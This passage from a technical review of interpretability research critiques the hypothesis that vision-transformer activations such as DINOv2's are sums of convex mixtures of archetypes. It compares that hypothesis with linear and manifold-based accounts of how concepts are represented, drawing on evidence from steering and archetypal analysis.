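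DINOv2-B does not meet this assumption. A head computes a token's 261 scores from a query of only 64 numbers, so it cannot set all the scores independently. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) proves that a head can produce any positive weights for linearly independent tokens if its size is at least the number of tokens. A smaller head cannot produce some patterns for some inputs. This limit can affect performance. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports that transformers of several sizes could not solve a regression task unless the head size was close to the dimension of the input.

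However, a head might reach every point of its hull without producing every set of weights, because different weights can give the same output. Suppose a head has one-dimensional queries and three tokens with keys 0, 1 and 2, so that a query q gives scores of 0, q and 2q. If the values are also 0, 1 and 2, the output can be any number between 0 and 2, the whole interior of the hull. If the values are 0, 1 and 0, the hull runs from 0 to 1, but the output never exceeds 1/3, because the middle token never gets more than a third of the weight. Whether a head can reach its whole hull therefore depends on how its keys and values are related.

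The proof by Fel and colleagues chooses a suitable query for each head separately, but in a transformer all 12 queries come from the same token. Changing that token also changes its key and value, and therefore the hull. Layer normalisation fixes the size of the vector from which the queries come, so with given keys the scores have a maximum and a head cannot get arbitrarily close to a corner. For DINOv2, the derivation therefore supports only the weaker claim that each attention output lies somewhere inside the sum.

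### From attention outputs to activations

The derivation does not depend on training, so it also holds for a transformer with random weights, or for a trained one given an image of pure noise. It therefore cannot show that DINOv2 has learned meaningful landmarks. The archetypes are the projected values of 261 tokens, and the proof does not require any of them to represent a concept such as "rabbit".

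These archetypes also change with every image, since a head computes its values from that image's tokens, but the MRH requires one set of archetypes for the whole layer. Suppose a head's hull is the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) for one image and from (0, 0) to (0, 2) for another. Their union is an L, which is not convex. Pooling the archetypes would give a full triangle, but the head cannot produce most of its points, such as (0.5, 0.5), for either image.

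One could try to close this gap by showing that the values stay within fixed hulls. If every value is a sum of one point from each of the same fixed tiles, then so is every weighted average of values, because averaging points from one tile gives another point in that tile. Attention would then preserve a shared set of archetypes, but not sparsity. If rabbit patches use an animal tile and grass patches use a plant tile, a token that attends to both uses two tiles.

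*The Polytopal Neural Network* (2026) avoids the problem by building the shared set into the network. In one experiment on 100 ImageNet classes, the network represents every image location as a convex combination of 200 archetypes common to all images. The underlying model is ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. The experiment shows that a network can work with fixed archetypes and a single hull, but not that DINOv2, which wasn't built this way, does the same.

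Even with fixed archetypes, the derivation would cover only the output of an attention block. Three other operations shape the activations:

- **Residual addition.** Each block adds its output to the vector already there. If that vector and the output each lie in a known set, their sum lies in the Minkowski sum of the two sets, but may fill little of it. Suppose one entry of a token is x, between 0 and 1, and attention adds −x. The result is always 0, although the Minkowski sum runs from −1 to 1.
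- **Feedforward blocks.** Nonlinear functions do not preserve weighted averages. If a function sets negative numbers to zero, it turns −1 and 1 into 0 and 1. Halfway between the inputs is 0, which stays 0, but halfway between the outputs is 0.5. Fel and colleagues raise the question of such functions, but none of their lemmas answers it.
- **Layer normalisation.** This step divides each token by its own standard deviation, so it is not an affine map. Fel and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that many normalisations become affine once the mean and variance are fixed after training. Layer normalisation does not, because it computes both afresh for every token.

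The network's final layer normalisation makes an exact version of the MRH impossible for activations recorded after it. Before the learned rescaling, it gives every token practically the same length, √768 or about 27.7, so the tokens lie on a sphere. The rescaling stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid and may shift it. The point halfway between two different points on such a surface lies inside it, so the activations cannot form a convex set with more than one point. Fel and colleagues probably used activations recorded after this normalisation, since they suggest that it may give them an ellipsoidal shape.

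A looser version requires only that activations lie inside a sum of hulls. This avoids the contradiction but on its own barely constrains the activations, because any bounded set of points in 768 dimensions fits inside a single polytope with 769 corners. To be informative, the looser version must also limit the number of archetypes, the size of the hulls, or how much empty space they contain.

### All tiles or only a few

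The first two conditions of the definition also conflict. The first requires an activation to contain one point from every tile, but the second allows only a few tiles to contribute. For example, a patch of clear sky would need a point from the animal tile under the first condition but not the second.

Leaving out a tile is the same as adding zero, so the two conditions can agree only if the hull of an inactive tile contains zero (unless the contributions of several tiles cancel). A tile could have zero as one of its archetypes, meaning "no animal", or its archetypes could surround zero. If an inactive tile always contributes the same non-zero point, one could subtract this point from the tile and add it to a general offset, but the definition has no offset.

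Even with this, the two conditions are not equivalent. Suppose there are 100 tiles, each a segment from zero along its own axis. The sum of the segments' far endpoints belongs to the full Minkowski sum, so the first condition allows it as an activation, but the second excludes it because no sum of a few tiles can reach it.

The fuller version offers a possible solution, because it includes a union over attention patterns in which different inputs select different tiles. We could define the possible activations as all sums of points from a small number of tiles, without requiring them to fill the sum of all tiles. This set is generally not convex, so the average of two possible activations may not itself be possible. It also fits the rabbit example better, since most patches do not need an animal tile.

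Attention does not explain the sparsity either. In the derivation, each head supplies a tile, and all 12 heads contribute to every token. A head can contribute almost nothing by attending mainly to tokens whose values are close to zero, but the softmax does not make it do so. The proposition that attention "realizes" the MRH therefore supports sums of convex mixtures, but not the condition that few tiles are active.

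### Directions as tiles with two archetypes

If we define possible activations as sums from a few tiles, the MRH includes a bounded version of the linear hypothesis. Suppose an atom d has a coefficient z that is never negative and never exceeds some maximum M. Then

zd = (1 − z/M) × 0 + (z/M) × Md.

The right-hand side is a convex combination of two archetypes, zero and Md, so the atom is a tile whose hull is a line segment. If a grass atom has a maximum strength of 5, "grass at strength 2" lies 40% of the way from "no grass" to the strongest grass in the data.

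The same conversion works for a whole dictionary. The 32,000 atoms for DINOv2 become 32,000 tiles with two archetypes each, and about eight tiles are active per token. An inactive tile has all its weight on the zero archetype, so inactive tiles are no longer a problem. The conversion assumes that coefficients are non-negative and bounded above. Non-negative codes meet the first condition, and any finite set of images meets the second because each coefficient has a largest value there.

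The two hypotheses are therefore compatible, and evidence for sparse sums of directions does not count against the MRH. Fel and colleagues avoid saying that their results contradict the linear hypothesis. The MRH adds to the linear hypothesis only where tiles have more than two archetypes or do not start at zero.

Such tiles can describe several things that the linear definition handles badly. White and black shirts can be the two ends of one segment through zero, rather than two opposite atoms. Position can be a flat tile that is active on every patch. Animal archetypes can have similar directions because they belong to the same tile, and nothing requires them to be nearly orthogonal. But this flexibility makes the MRH harder to refute, because one can always add corners to a tile until it fits.

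The clearest difference is in how weights behave within a tile. If rabbit, fox and cat are corners of one triangle, their weights on any token must add up to one, whereas if they are three separate segments, one token can have all three at full strength. To support the triangle, researchers would have to find that the weights always add up to one in tiles they chose before looking at the results.

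### Two descriptions of one hexagon

Even if the MRH were exactly true, the activations alone might not show which tiles produced them. A regular hexagon is enough to demonstrate this. Take three vectors of length one, p = (1, 0), q = (0.5, 0.87) and r = (−0.5, 0.87). Because p + r = q, two different sets of tiles give the same shape:

| Description | Tiles |
|---|---|
| Three segments | from 0 to p, from 0 to q, from 0 to r |
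| Two opposite triangles | corners 0, p and q; corners 0, q and r |

Both sums give the hexagon with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1.5, 0.87), (1, 1.73), (0, 1.73) and (−0.5, 0.87). Both also use six archetypes if we count zero once in each tile, so preferring fewer archetypes would not decide between them. But they describe different concepts. In the first, three properties vary independently from absent to fully present. In the second, a token combines two parts, each of which is one of three options or a mixture of them.

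The code can be ambiguous even when we know the tiles. For example, we can reach the hexagon's centre, q, by taking q from the first triangle and zero from the second, zero from the first and q from the second, or p from the first and r from the second.

Fel and colleagues make a stronger claim, that even simple polytopes can be divided into line segments in infinitely many ways, "with varying directions and lengths". Their proof does not show that the directions can vary. In their worked example, they write a rectangle as the sum of a horizontal and a vertical segment, then split the horizontal one into two shorter horizontal segments. They could split it at infinitely many points, but the directions would stay the same.

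The directions of the segments have to stay the same, because every side of a sum of segments is parallel to one of the segments, and every segment is parallel to some side. A rectangle can therefore only be a sum of segments parallel to its sides, and the same rule fixes the three directions for the hexagon. Splitting a segment into parallel pieces matters little for interpretation, because all the pieces vary along the same line. The hexagon's second description matters more because it uses tiles of another shape.

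The general part of the proof also has a gap. It represents each convex set by its support function, which gives the set's furthest extent in every direction. Adding sets adds their support functions, so splitting a polytope into tiles means splitting its support function into several. According to the proof, we can subtract any smaller support function and keep the remainder as the second tile. But the remainder need not be the support function of any set. For example, subtracting a segment's support function from a triangle's does not leave the support function of a convex set, because a triangle can be split only into smaller copies of itself, apart from shifts. The conclusion that tiles are often not unique is still correct, as the hexagon shows, but how ambiguous they are depends on the shape.

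How often activations fall in each part of a shape could help to decide between descriptions that give the same shape. The points have a standard deviation of 0.35 along each axis if the weights on the three segments are independent and evenly distributed, compared with 0.29 if the points in the two triangles are independent and evenly distributed. With enough data, researchers could therefore tell the two descriptions apart, but only by assuming how the weights are distributed, which nobody knows for DINOv2.

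### What the rest of the network could reveal

Fel and colleagues suggest using information from inside the network. The final activation contains only the total, but researchers can record the parts as the network computes them. For one attention block, these parts include each head's attention weights, values and separate output. If three heads had produced the hexagon, each with one segment, their outputs would show three segments, which would rule out the two-triangle description.

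The recorded weights also show which of several possible codes the network used. A head's output has only 64 numbers, so many combinations of 261 weights could produce it, but the network computed only one of them. Including the earlier layers extends this decomposition to the whole activation, which is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of 144 attention heads and 12 feedforward blocks. The feedforward outputs are also available, but the derivation gives no reason to describe them as convex mixtures.

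This information identifies the tiles only if each head corresponds to one tile. One head might carry both position and depth, and several heads might each carry part of the animal category. The recorded archetypes are also the values of particular tokens in particular images. To identify a fixed tile for animals, researchers would have to find landmarks that recur across many images and show that the same few landmarks can replace each image's own values.

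## Tests of the convex-mixture account

Fel and colleagues report three tests of the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, one for each condition in its definition. All three use tokens from the last layer of DINOv2-B for ImageNet validation images. They call the results "compatible evidence, not proof" because several mechanisms could produce the same patterns, and they add that the evidence is observational and comes from one model. They report few numbers, mainly an estimate of about ten archetypes per image. They do not state how many tokens or neighbours they used.

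### Straight lines and paths through neighbours

Fel and colleagues tested the first condition, that activations fill a Minkowski sum, by moving from one token to another along two kinds of path. The first was a straight line. The second was the shortest route along links between each token and its nearest neighbours by cosine distance (one minus the cosine). They then measured the distance from each point on a path to the nearest real token. Straight lines quickly moved away from the data, while the paths through neighbours stayed close to it.

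They interpret the neighbour paths as series of short, straight steps along the faces of polytopes that together appear curved. But a Minkowski sum of convex sets is itself convex, so the first condition predicts that a straight line between two possible activations stays within the set of possible activations. Taken at face value, the result is evidence against the first condition, which it was meant to support.

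The result does fit the looser version of the hypothesis, in which different tokens use different tiles. If rabbit patches use an animal tile and cloud patches use a weather tile, the point halfway between a rabbit and a cloud would need both tiles at half strength, and perhaps no real token combines them that way. The result would also fit a single convex set that tokens fill unevenly, with most near the edges and very few in the middle.

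But the linear hypothesis makes the same prediction. If two tokens have eight active atoms each and none in common, the point halfway between them has 16 active atoms, twice the limit.

A more basic problem with the measurement is that most points inside a high-dimensional convex set are far from any data. For example, the Minkowski sum of 100 segments, each running from −1 to 1 along its own axis, is a box, and the first condition holds exactly if tokens fill it. If a million tokens are spread evenly through the box, two picked at random will be nearly at right angles, so their midpoint has a cosine of about 0.71 with each. Its cosine with any other token will almost certainly be below 0.5, so the nearest data are the two endpoints, at a cosine distance of 0.29.

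A path through neighbours stays closer to the tokens in the same box because each step ends at a real token, where the distance is zero. Between tokens, the distance rises to only about 0.15. Straight lines would therefore seem to leave the data, and neighbour paths to follow it, even in a set that contains every straight line between its points. So the result neither supports nor refutes the first condition.

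A useful baseline would be artificial data with the same covariance as the activations but no tiles. The looser version of the hypothesis also predicts, more specifically, that a straight line between two tokens with the same active tiles should stay closer to the data than an equally long line between tokens with different active tiles. Testing this would require identifying the tiles beforehand.

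### Ten archetypes for each image

Fel and colleagues tested the second condition, that activations have convex codes, by comparing archetypal analysis with a sparse autoencoder. Archetypal analysis is the special case of the MRH with a single active tile, so every reconstruction must lie in one convex hull. With about ten archetypes per image, it reconstructed the tokens at least as well as the autoencoder. Fel and colleagues find this striking because archetypal analysis is much more constrained.

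The comparison is uneven, however, because archetypal analysis chooses new archetypes for each image from the tokens it then reconstructs, while the autoencoder has to use the same dictionary for every image. For an image with 261 tokens, archetypal analysis uses 7,680 numbers for ten archetypes and another 2,610 for their weights. If the autoencoder is the large one described earlier, it uses about 2,088 non-zero coefficients, plus a record of which atoms they belong to. But it can choose from 32,000 atoms, which hold 24.6 million numbers learned from other images.

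Archetypal analysis is also certain to reach a lower error than the autoencoder if it has enough archetypes. *Pattern-Guided Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that with as many archetypes as data points, the archetypes can be the data points themselves, so the reconstruction is perfect. With 261 archetypes for 261 tokens, the error would be zero for any image and any network. The finding is only that the error drops to the autoencoder's level at around ten archetypes.

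Whether ten is impressively few depends on how well other methods do when researchers fit them to each image too. Two controls would be particularly useful, because the error of archetypal analysis always lies between theirs, provided each method finds its best solution:

- **Principal components.** Ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions, just as the three corners of a triangle span a plane. The average token and nine principal components give the best possible fit in nine dimensions, so they do at least as well as ten archetypes.
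- **Clustering.** One could sort an image's tokens into ten clusters and replace each token with its cluster's average. This is a convex code that puts all its weight on one archetype, so the best ten archetypes do at least as well.

Even a good fit can come from data without corners. Suppose tokens fill a disc evenly:

| Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Clustering into three groups | 61% |
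| Three archetypes, evenly spaced on the rim | 93% |
| Two principal components | 100% |

Ten archetypes might fit the tokens well simply because the tokens vary in few dimensions. Fel and colleagues had already found that a few principal components account for much of the variation among the patches of an image. In two dimensions, three archetypes explain 93% of the variance of a disc, even though a disc has no corners, because the triangle they form covers the middle of the disc and comes fairly close to the rest.

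The comparison would tell us more if the tokens varied about equally in all nine dimensions. A shape with ten corners fills a much smaller fraction of a nine-dimensional ball than a triangle does of a disc, so archetypes would fit a ball-shaped distribution badly. If archetypes fit such tokens nearly as well as nine principal components do, that would be evidence that the distribution has corners.

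A third control would be a sparse dictionary of ten atoms for each image, with only a few active per token. If it did as well as ten archetypes, the result would give no reason to prefer landmarks to directions.

Fel and colleagues also argue that tokens concentrate on low-dimensional polytopes because a random point in a high-dimensional space is very unlikely to lie in the convex hull of a few others. This argument supports the claim that tokens concentrate in a low-dimensional region, but not that the region is a polytope. The patches of an image are far from random points, since many show the same surface or object. Archetypal analysis also reconstructs a token outside the hull as the nearest point inside it, so a low reconstruction error doesn't mean that the tokens are in the hull.

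Even with fair controls, the test would not examine the sum of tiles, which distinguishes the MRH from ordinary archetypal analysis. If three triangular tiles varied independently within an image, each in its own plane, their sum could have 27 corners, so ten archetypes could only approximate it. A very good fit with ten would therefore suggest that one tile is enough for most images, making the sum less necessary.

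The archetypes are also specific to each image, but the definition requires one set for the whole layer. Researchers could test that requirement by learning archetypes from some images and using them to reconstruct tokens from others.

### Blocks after clustering

Under the third condition, archetypes from the same tile should form a block in ZᵀZ, the table of how strongly archetypes are active together. Fel and colleagues computed this table from archetypal codes and reordered it by clustering. The reordered table has bright squares along the diagonal, which they interpret as groups of archetypes that work together under a convex constraint.

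Clustering can produce such squares from data that have no tiles. Suppose tokens are spread evenly along the edges of a 12-sided polygon whose corners are the archetypes. Each token is a mixture of the two corners at the ends of its edge, so only neighbouring corners are active together. A clustering algorithm that forms four groups might put three consecutive corners in each. Then 8 of the 12 pairs within groups are active together (67%), compared with 4 of the 54 pairs between groups (7%). The table would show four clear squares, but the polygon is a single ring, and moving every group boundary by one corner would give an equally good division.

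Image categories could have the same effect. Archetypes for fur and whiskers would be active in photographs of animals, and archetypes for windows and roofs in photographs of buildings. The blocks would then reflect which things occur together in ImageNet, and a linear dictionary could have them too.

It is also unclear why tiles should appear as blocks in this analysis. As the earlier two-tile example showed, archetypes from the same tile can be less active together than archetypes from different tiles. Archetypal analysis is also meant to find the corners of the whole set of activations, and each corner of a Minkowski sum combines one corner from every tile. An archetype would therefore stand for "rabbit, on the left, in the foreground" rather than "rabbit" alone, and blocks of such archetypes need not match the animal, position and depth tiles.

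Fel and colleagues found little sign of separate groups in the co-activation table of their sparse autoencoder, but they judged that table differently from the archetype table. For the autoencoder, they compared the table's spectrum, which doesn't depend on the order of the rows, with those of random and shuffled tables. For the archetypes, they show a reordered table without a baseline. The two results therefore don't by themselves show that archetypes reveal structure that directions miss. Applying both checks to both tables would make them comparable.

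A better test would check, on new images, whether the weights inside a block always have the same total, as they must in a tile. Shuffling each archetype's weights across tokens would give a baseline for how strong the blocks look by chance, but it would not rule out rings or image categories, because shuffling destroys those as well.

### Mixtures compared with random groups

Levinson (2026) shows how such a baseline can work in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of a language model. Levinson looked for simplices, shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra in which each point has a unique set of mixture weights. A network could use a simplex to represent its uncertainty about a hidden state, since probabilities, like mixture weights, are non-negative and sum to one.

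Levinson first tried the method on a small transformer trained on artificial sequences that combined five independent hidden processes. Without labels, the method recovered all five mixtures and the right number of corners for each, although the average fit was moderate (R² = 0.61). This is encouraging for the MRH because it suggests that a transformer can represent several independent convex mixtures at once and that researchers can separate them. But the training data, unlike photographs, came from exactly such processes.

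In the language model Gemma-2-9B, Levinson grouped the atoms of a sparse autoencoder by direction and fitted a neural-network version of archetypal analysis to each group's contribution to the activations. Thirteen groups passed a geometric screening and looked like simplices with three or four corners. Three groups passed the same screening when Levinson grouped the atoms at random, so a simplex-like shape can arise by chance.

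Levinson also warns of "tiling artifacts", in which several atoms each cover a different part of one variable. Together they can look like a simplex even though the network isn't mixing anything. Levinson tested for this by checking whether the mixture weights predicted the model's next-word probabilities better than the best single atom did. They did for five of the 13 real groups and none of the random groups. Two of the five showed this advantage both near the corners and in the interior, and the other three showed it in only one of those places.

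Three random groups are too few for a firm conclusion. If the five groups that passed had been picked by chance from the 16, all three random groups would have failed 29% of the time. The test also favored the mixture, because a triangle has two free weights while a single atom supplies only one number. A comparison with the best pair of atoms would be fairer.

Researchers could run a similar test on DINOv2. They would check whether the weights within a proposed animal tile predict an image label better than an equal number of directions do, and repeat the test with randomly assembled tiles.

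### When pushing harder stops helping

Steering should in principle distinguish the two hypotheses. Under the MRH, pushing a token towards "rabbit" raises its rabbit weight until the weight reaches one and the token is at the landmark. Any further push takes it outside the tile, so Fel and colleagues conclude that steering has a strict maximum. The linear hypothesis sets no upper limit on a coefficient, so it implies no point at which the effect should stop growing.

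Fel and colleagues illustrate the difference with a drawing rather than an experiment. In it, a token pushed along a fixed direction first approaches a landmark and then moves away, while a token pushed towards the landmark keeps getting closer. The same would be true of any point, because the distance between a point and a token moving past it in a straight line always falls and then rises. An experiment would need to test whether the network's behaviour changes at the landmark.

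As behavioural evidence, they cite work by Wu, Mueller, Karvonen and their respective colleagues in which the gains from steering level off, and work by Hedström, Templeton and their colleagues in which the gains reverse. They present these findings only as something the MRH could explain.

Levinson's experiments on Gemma-2-9B show why such reversals are hard to interpret. Levinson pushed activations towards the corners of simplices at scales of 1, 5 and 20, then had another language model judge whether the text matched the target corner. The strongest push worked best for only four of the eight real groups with sufficiently clear meanings, and for only one of the three random groups. Stronger pushes can therefore stop helping even where there is no reason to expect a landmark. The overall scores also overlapped, ranging from 0.12 to 0.42 for the real groups and from 0.15 to 0.36 for the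 random ones.

Normalisation alone could cause both the levelling off and the reversal. Each block of a transformer reads a normalised copy of the token, so what counts is how large the added concept is relative to everything else. Suppose a token has length 10, and we add a concept direction of length one, at right angles to it, with strength s. If normalisation rescales the result to length one (ignoring its other steps), the copy contains the concept at strength s/√(100 + s²) and the original content at 10/√(100 + s²):

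| Push (s) | Concept | Original content | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The concept's strength levels off just below one. If success also depends on the original content, as it does when a text must stay fluent, the result could behave more like the product, which peaks at 10 and then falls. This example has no landmarks, and the concept is perfectly linear.

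The choice of measure can also create or hide a plateau. If researchers steer DINOv2's final activations and read them with a linear probe, the probe's score increases linearly with steering strength, whatever the geometry of the activations. If they convert the score to a probability, it levels off near one because a probability can't exceed one. For a useful test, researchers would have to steer an earlier layer and measure how the rest of the network responds.

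Another possible cause is that the push moves activations away from those that real images produce. The later layers learned to process activations from real images, and nothing in training made them respond sensibly to others. A large enough push will probably disrupt them under either hypothesis. Each coefficient in a linear dictionary also has a largest value on any finite set of images, so someone who thinks concepts are directions would expect trouble somewhere beyond that value. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* states that adding a scaled vector works when a concept lies on a straight line, so trouble could start earlier on a curved surface.

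The MRH makes predictions that these explanations do not. A token with a rabbit weight of 0.8 is closer to the landmark than one with a weight of 0.2, so it should need a smaller push to reach its maximum, whereas in the normalisation example the best push depends on the token's length. The MRH also predicts that as the rabbit weight rises, the weights of other animals fall to zero while those for position and depth stay the same.

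Testing the convex-mixture account would require landmarks and tiles identified from other images. Researchers would also need to steer only within the animal tile, because moving the whole activation towards a rabbit landmark would eventually replace everything else in the token, including its position. Moving the activation towards a randomly chosen real token would be a useful control, because that path also ends at a real activation.

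### Archetypes and convex regions in other studies

Independent work offers some support for describing vision transformers with archetypes, though not for the MRH as a whole. In *Explaining Latent Representations of Neural Networks with Archetypal Analysis*, Wedenborg, Dorszewski and colleagues (2026), none of whom worked on the DINOv2 study, applied archetypal analysis to each layer of convolutional networks and vision transformers on several classification tasks. They report that the archetypes are robust and do not depend on the dataset, and use them to explain individual decisions as convex combinations of extreme points.

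If archetypes are the same across datasets, a layer could have a shared set of landmarks, as the MRH requires. This would help with a problem in the comparison by Fel and colleagues, where each image had its own archetypes. However, archetypal analysis describes any data as convex combinations, just as a sparse autoencoder describes any data as sums of directions. It also uses a single hull, so it doesn't test whether activations are sums of several mixtures. Stability is somewhat better evidence than a good fit, but a stable method can still impose the wrong shape, as the archetypal autoencoder showed for directions.

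Fel and colleagues also cite Tětková and colleagues (2025) as evidence that activations have a convex organisation, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* cites them for the same point. Convexity in this sense usually concerns the region that belongs to one concept. There are two natural ways to measure it:

- Draw a straight line between two rabbit activations and check whether the network still classifies the points along it as rabbits.
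- Link each activation to its nearest neighbours, find the shortest path between two rabbits, and count how many activations along the way are also rabbits.

If a linear classifier labels two activations "rabbit", it also labels every point on the straight line between them "rabbit", so a test that checks these points always gives a perfect result. This is because the rabbit score is higher than each rival class's score on one side of a flat boundary, and the region on the rabbit side of all these boundaries is convex. The test is more informative in earlier layers, where the rest of the network is nonlinear, or when it uses the true labels of real images.

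Convex concept regions are compatible with both the linear representation hypothesis and the convex-mixture account, since a threshold along a direction also defines a convex region. The full set of activations may not be convex even if each concept's region is. For example, the point halfway between the activations of two rabbit images can lie in the region classified as "rabbit" even if no image produces that activation.

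As of October 2026, there seems to be no published direct test of the MRH by another group or on another vision transformer. For future work, Fel and colleagues suggest testing the predictions that the blocks in the codes match individual attention heads and that the subspaces of different heads combine additively. Both tests would use information from inside the network, whereas their own three tests used only the final activations, which they argue are generally not enough to determine the tiles.

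## Alternative geometries: curved manifolds, subspaces and regions

A concept can need more than one direction without being a mixture of landmarks. Several research groups have proposed that a concept is a plane, a curve or a region of activation space. This could also explain why atoms cluster and why training runs give different results, but nearly all the evidence comes from language models.

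### Features with more than one dimension

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) shows that in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the seven days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order. A circle needs two coordinates, such as the cosine and sine of an angle. If Monday is at angle zero, Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine, 0.62, and differ only in their sine.

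Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into simpler features. A feature is reducible if its coordinates are statistically independent, as they suggest latitude and longitude might be, or if its parts never occur together, as with breeds of dog. Their version of the linear hypothesis lets each term in the sum have several dimensions:

a = f₁V₁ + f₂V₂ + …

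Each Vᵢ holds the few directions that span one feature's subspace, and fᵢ holds the feature's coordinates in that subspace. As before, only a few features are active at once, and the subspaces are nearly orthogonal. If every feature has one dimension, this is the ordinary linear hypothesis.

Engels and colleagues present this as an extension of the linear hypothesis. They divide the hypothesis into two claims, that every concept lies on a line and that an activation is a sparse sum of concepts. They reject only the first. A circle also satisfies a = zD, since two atoms with signed coefficients can reconstruct it exactly. The interpretation changes, however, because neither atom alone represents a day.

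By the same definition, position in DINOv2 is probably two ordinary features. A patch's row and column are independent because every combination occurs once per image, so if the sheet that patch positions form in the last layers is roughly rectangular, it splits into a left–right direction and a top–bottom direction.

To search for irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped the atoms of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for days of the week, months of the year and years of the 20th century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility. The atoms in some clusters may therefore represent one feature together. But Engels and colleagues found few interpretable groups, and they don't know whether few exist or their method missed the others.

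Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 prompts correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

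### Whether anything lies between Monday and Tuesday

In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this interpretation on three language models and concluded that the days behave more like seven separate states.

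They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations of the seven days and moved an activation around it at constant speed. At layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the output barely changed near each day and changed abruptly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, it changed more smoothly. A smooth response to steering in a late layer may therefore only show how directly late activations determine the next word.

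Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size outside the ring's plane, along the direction that separates late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

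Gupta and colleagues' results on uncertainty also count against the idea that a model represents "Monday or Tuesday" as a convex mixture of two landmarks. Activations stayed near one of the two days and moved towards the ring's centre, with the radius falling by 21–27% at an even split. A mixture of the two days would instead lie on the straight line between them, halfway when both are equally likely. The observed pattern would fit a mixture of one day with "no particular day".

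They caution that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour may behave differently. Part of the step-like pattern also comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, although some of the pattern remained when they removed those names from the output.

Discreteness also matters for irreducibility. Engels and colleagues measure irreducibility partly by the largest share of cases that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. A high share suggests that the feature splits into simpler ones. Seven isolated points would score 29%, because a line can pass through two of them, while a filled circle would score about 22%.

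### Activations as sums of manifolds

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) replace flat subspaces with manifolds, which are smooth, low-dimensional shapes such as curves and surfaces. Fel and Lubana are again among the authors, but the only network they analyse here is the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They write an activation as

a = m₁ + m₂ + …, with one point from each of a few active manifolds.

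This model is the linear hypothesis when every manifold is a ray, a half-line starting at zero. The possible sums form a Minkowski sum, as in the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis (MRH), but of different sets. An MRH tile contains every point between its archetypes, so a tile with the days of the week as corners would include the point halfway between Monday and Thursday, which is not on the circle of days. Bhalla and colleagues reason about this model as a concrete case, without claiming that networks satisfy it.

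They distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder can represent a manifold. They call shattering and dilution two forms of tiling, because in both cases the atoms cover the manifold piece by piece:

| Regime | What happens along the manifold | How its atoms relate |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same small group of atoms stays active and only their strengths change | Active together |
| Shattering | Each atom covers one stretch and then hands over to the next | Mutually exclusive |
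| Dilution | Several overlapping atoms cover each stretch | Mixed |

Their main theorem guarantees capture of a manifold that fills k dimensions if some k atoms span those dimensions and the dictionary's coherence is below 1/(2k − 1). This limit is 0.33 for a circle and 0.14 for a shape that fills four dimensions. The large DINOv2 dictionary has a coherence close to 1, so the theorem would not guarantee capture there.

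The theorem also assumes an idealised encoder whose coefficients can be negative. With non-negative coefficients, two atoms reach only the wedge between them, so they can explain at most about 75% of the variance of a circle centred on zero. Three atoms can cover the whole circle, as fur, grass and water did in the plane, but at most two need to be active at any point. An ordinary autoencoder therefore has to switch atoms around the circle. The same is true of a flat disc, so some tiling comes from the non-negativity constraint rather than from curvature.

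### Known shapes in 128 dimensions

Bhalla and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data whose structure they knew. They built six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments, for a total of 48 manifolds. They scaled the manifolds to the same typical size and placed them in randomly oriented subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 atoms on two million of these activations, allowing between 3 and 25 active atoms.

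For each shape, they picked the few atoms that best matched its subspace, deleted the rest from the codes, and measured how well the remaining code rebuilt the shape's contribution. The score peaked at about four active atoms. Unrelated shapes shared atoms when fewer were active, and redundant atoms were active for the same point (dilution) when there were many more.

A peak at four active atoms is surprising because the shapes fill 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four of them at once should take about ten. Four active atoms allow only one per shape, and a single atom cannot represent position around a circle. When Bhalla and colleagues looked instead for groups of atoms that are active together, the groups were clearest with 8 to 16 active atoms, which is closer to what their definition implies.

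The benchmark is also easier than a real network in that its manifolds are not in superposition by the paper's own criterion, which requires their subspaces to have more dimensions in total than the space does. The 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total, just under the 128 available, although their random orientation still makes them overlap.

### Years, colours and temperatures in Llama

For the real model, Bhalla and colleagues collected activations at layer 19 from prompts that varied one quantity at a time. The activations for temperatures and ages lay along lines, those for days around a circle, those for years along a helix, and those for about 900 colours on a bowl-shaped surface. They then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on 500 million tokens of general text and analysed the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance.

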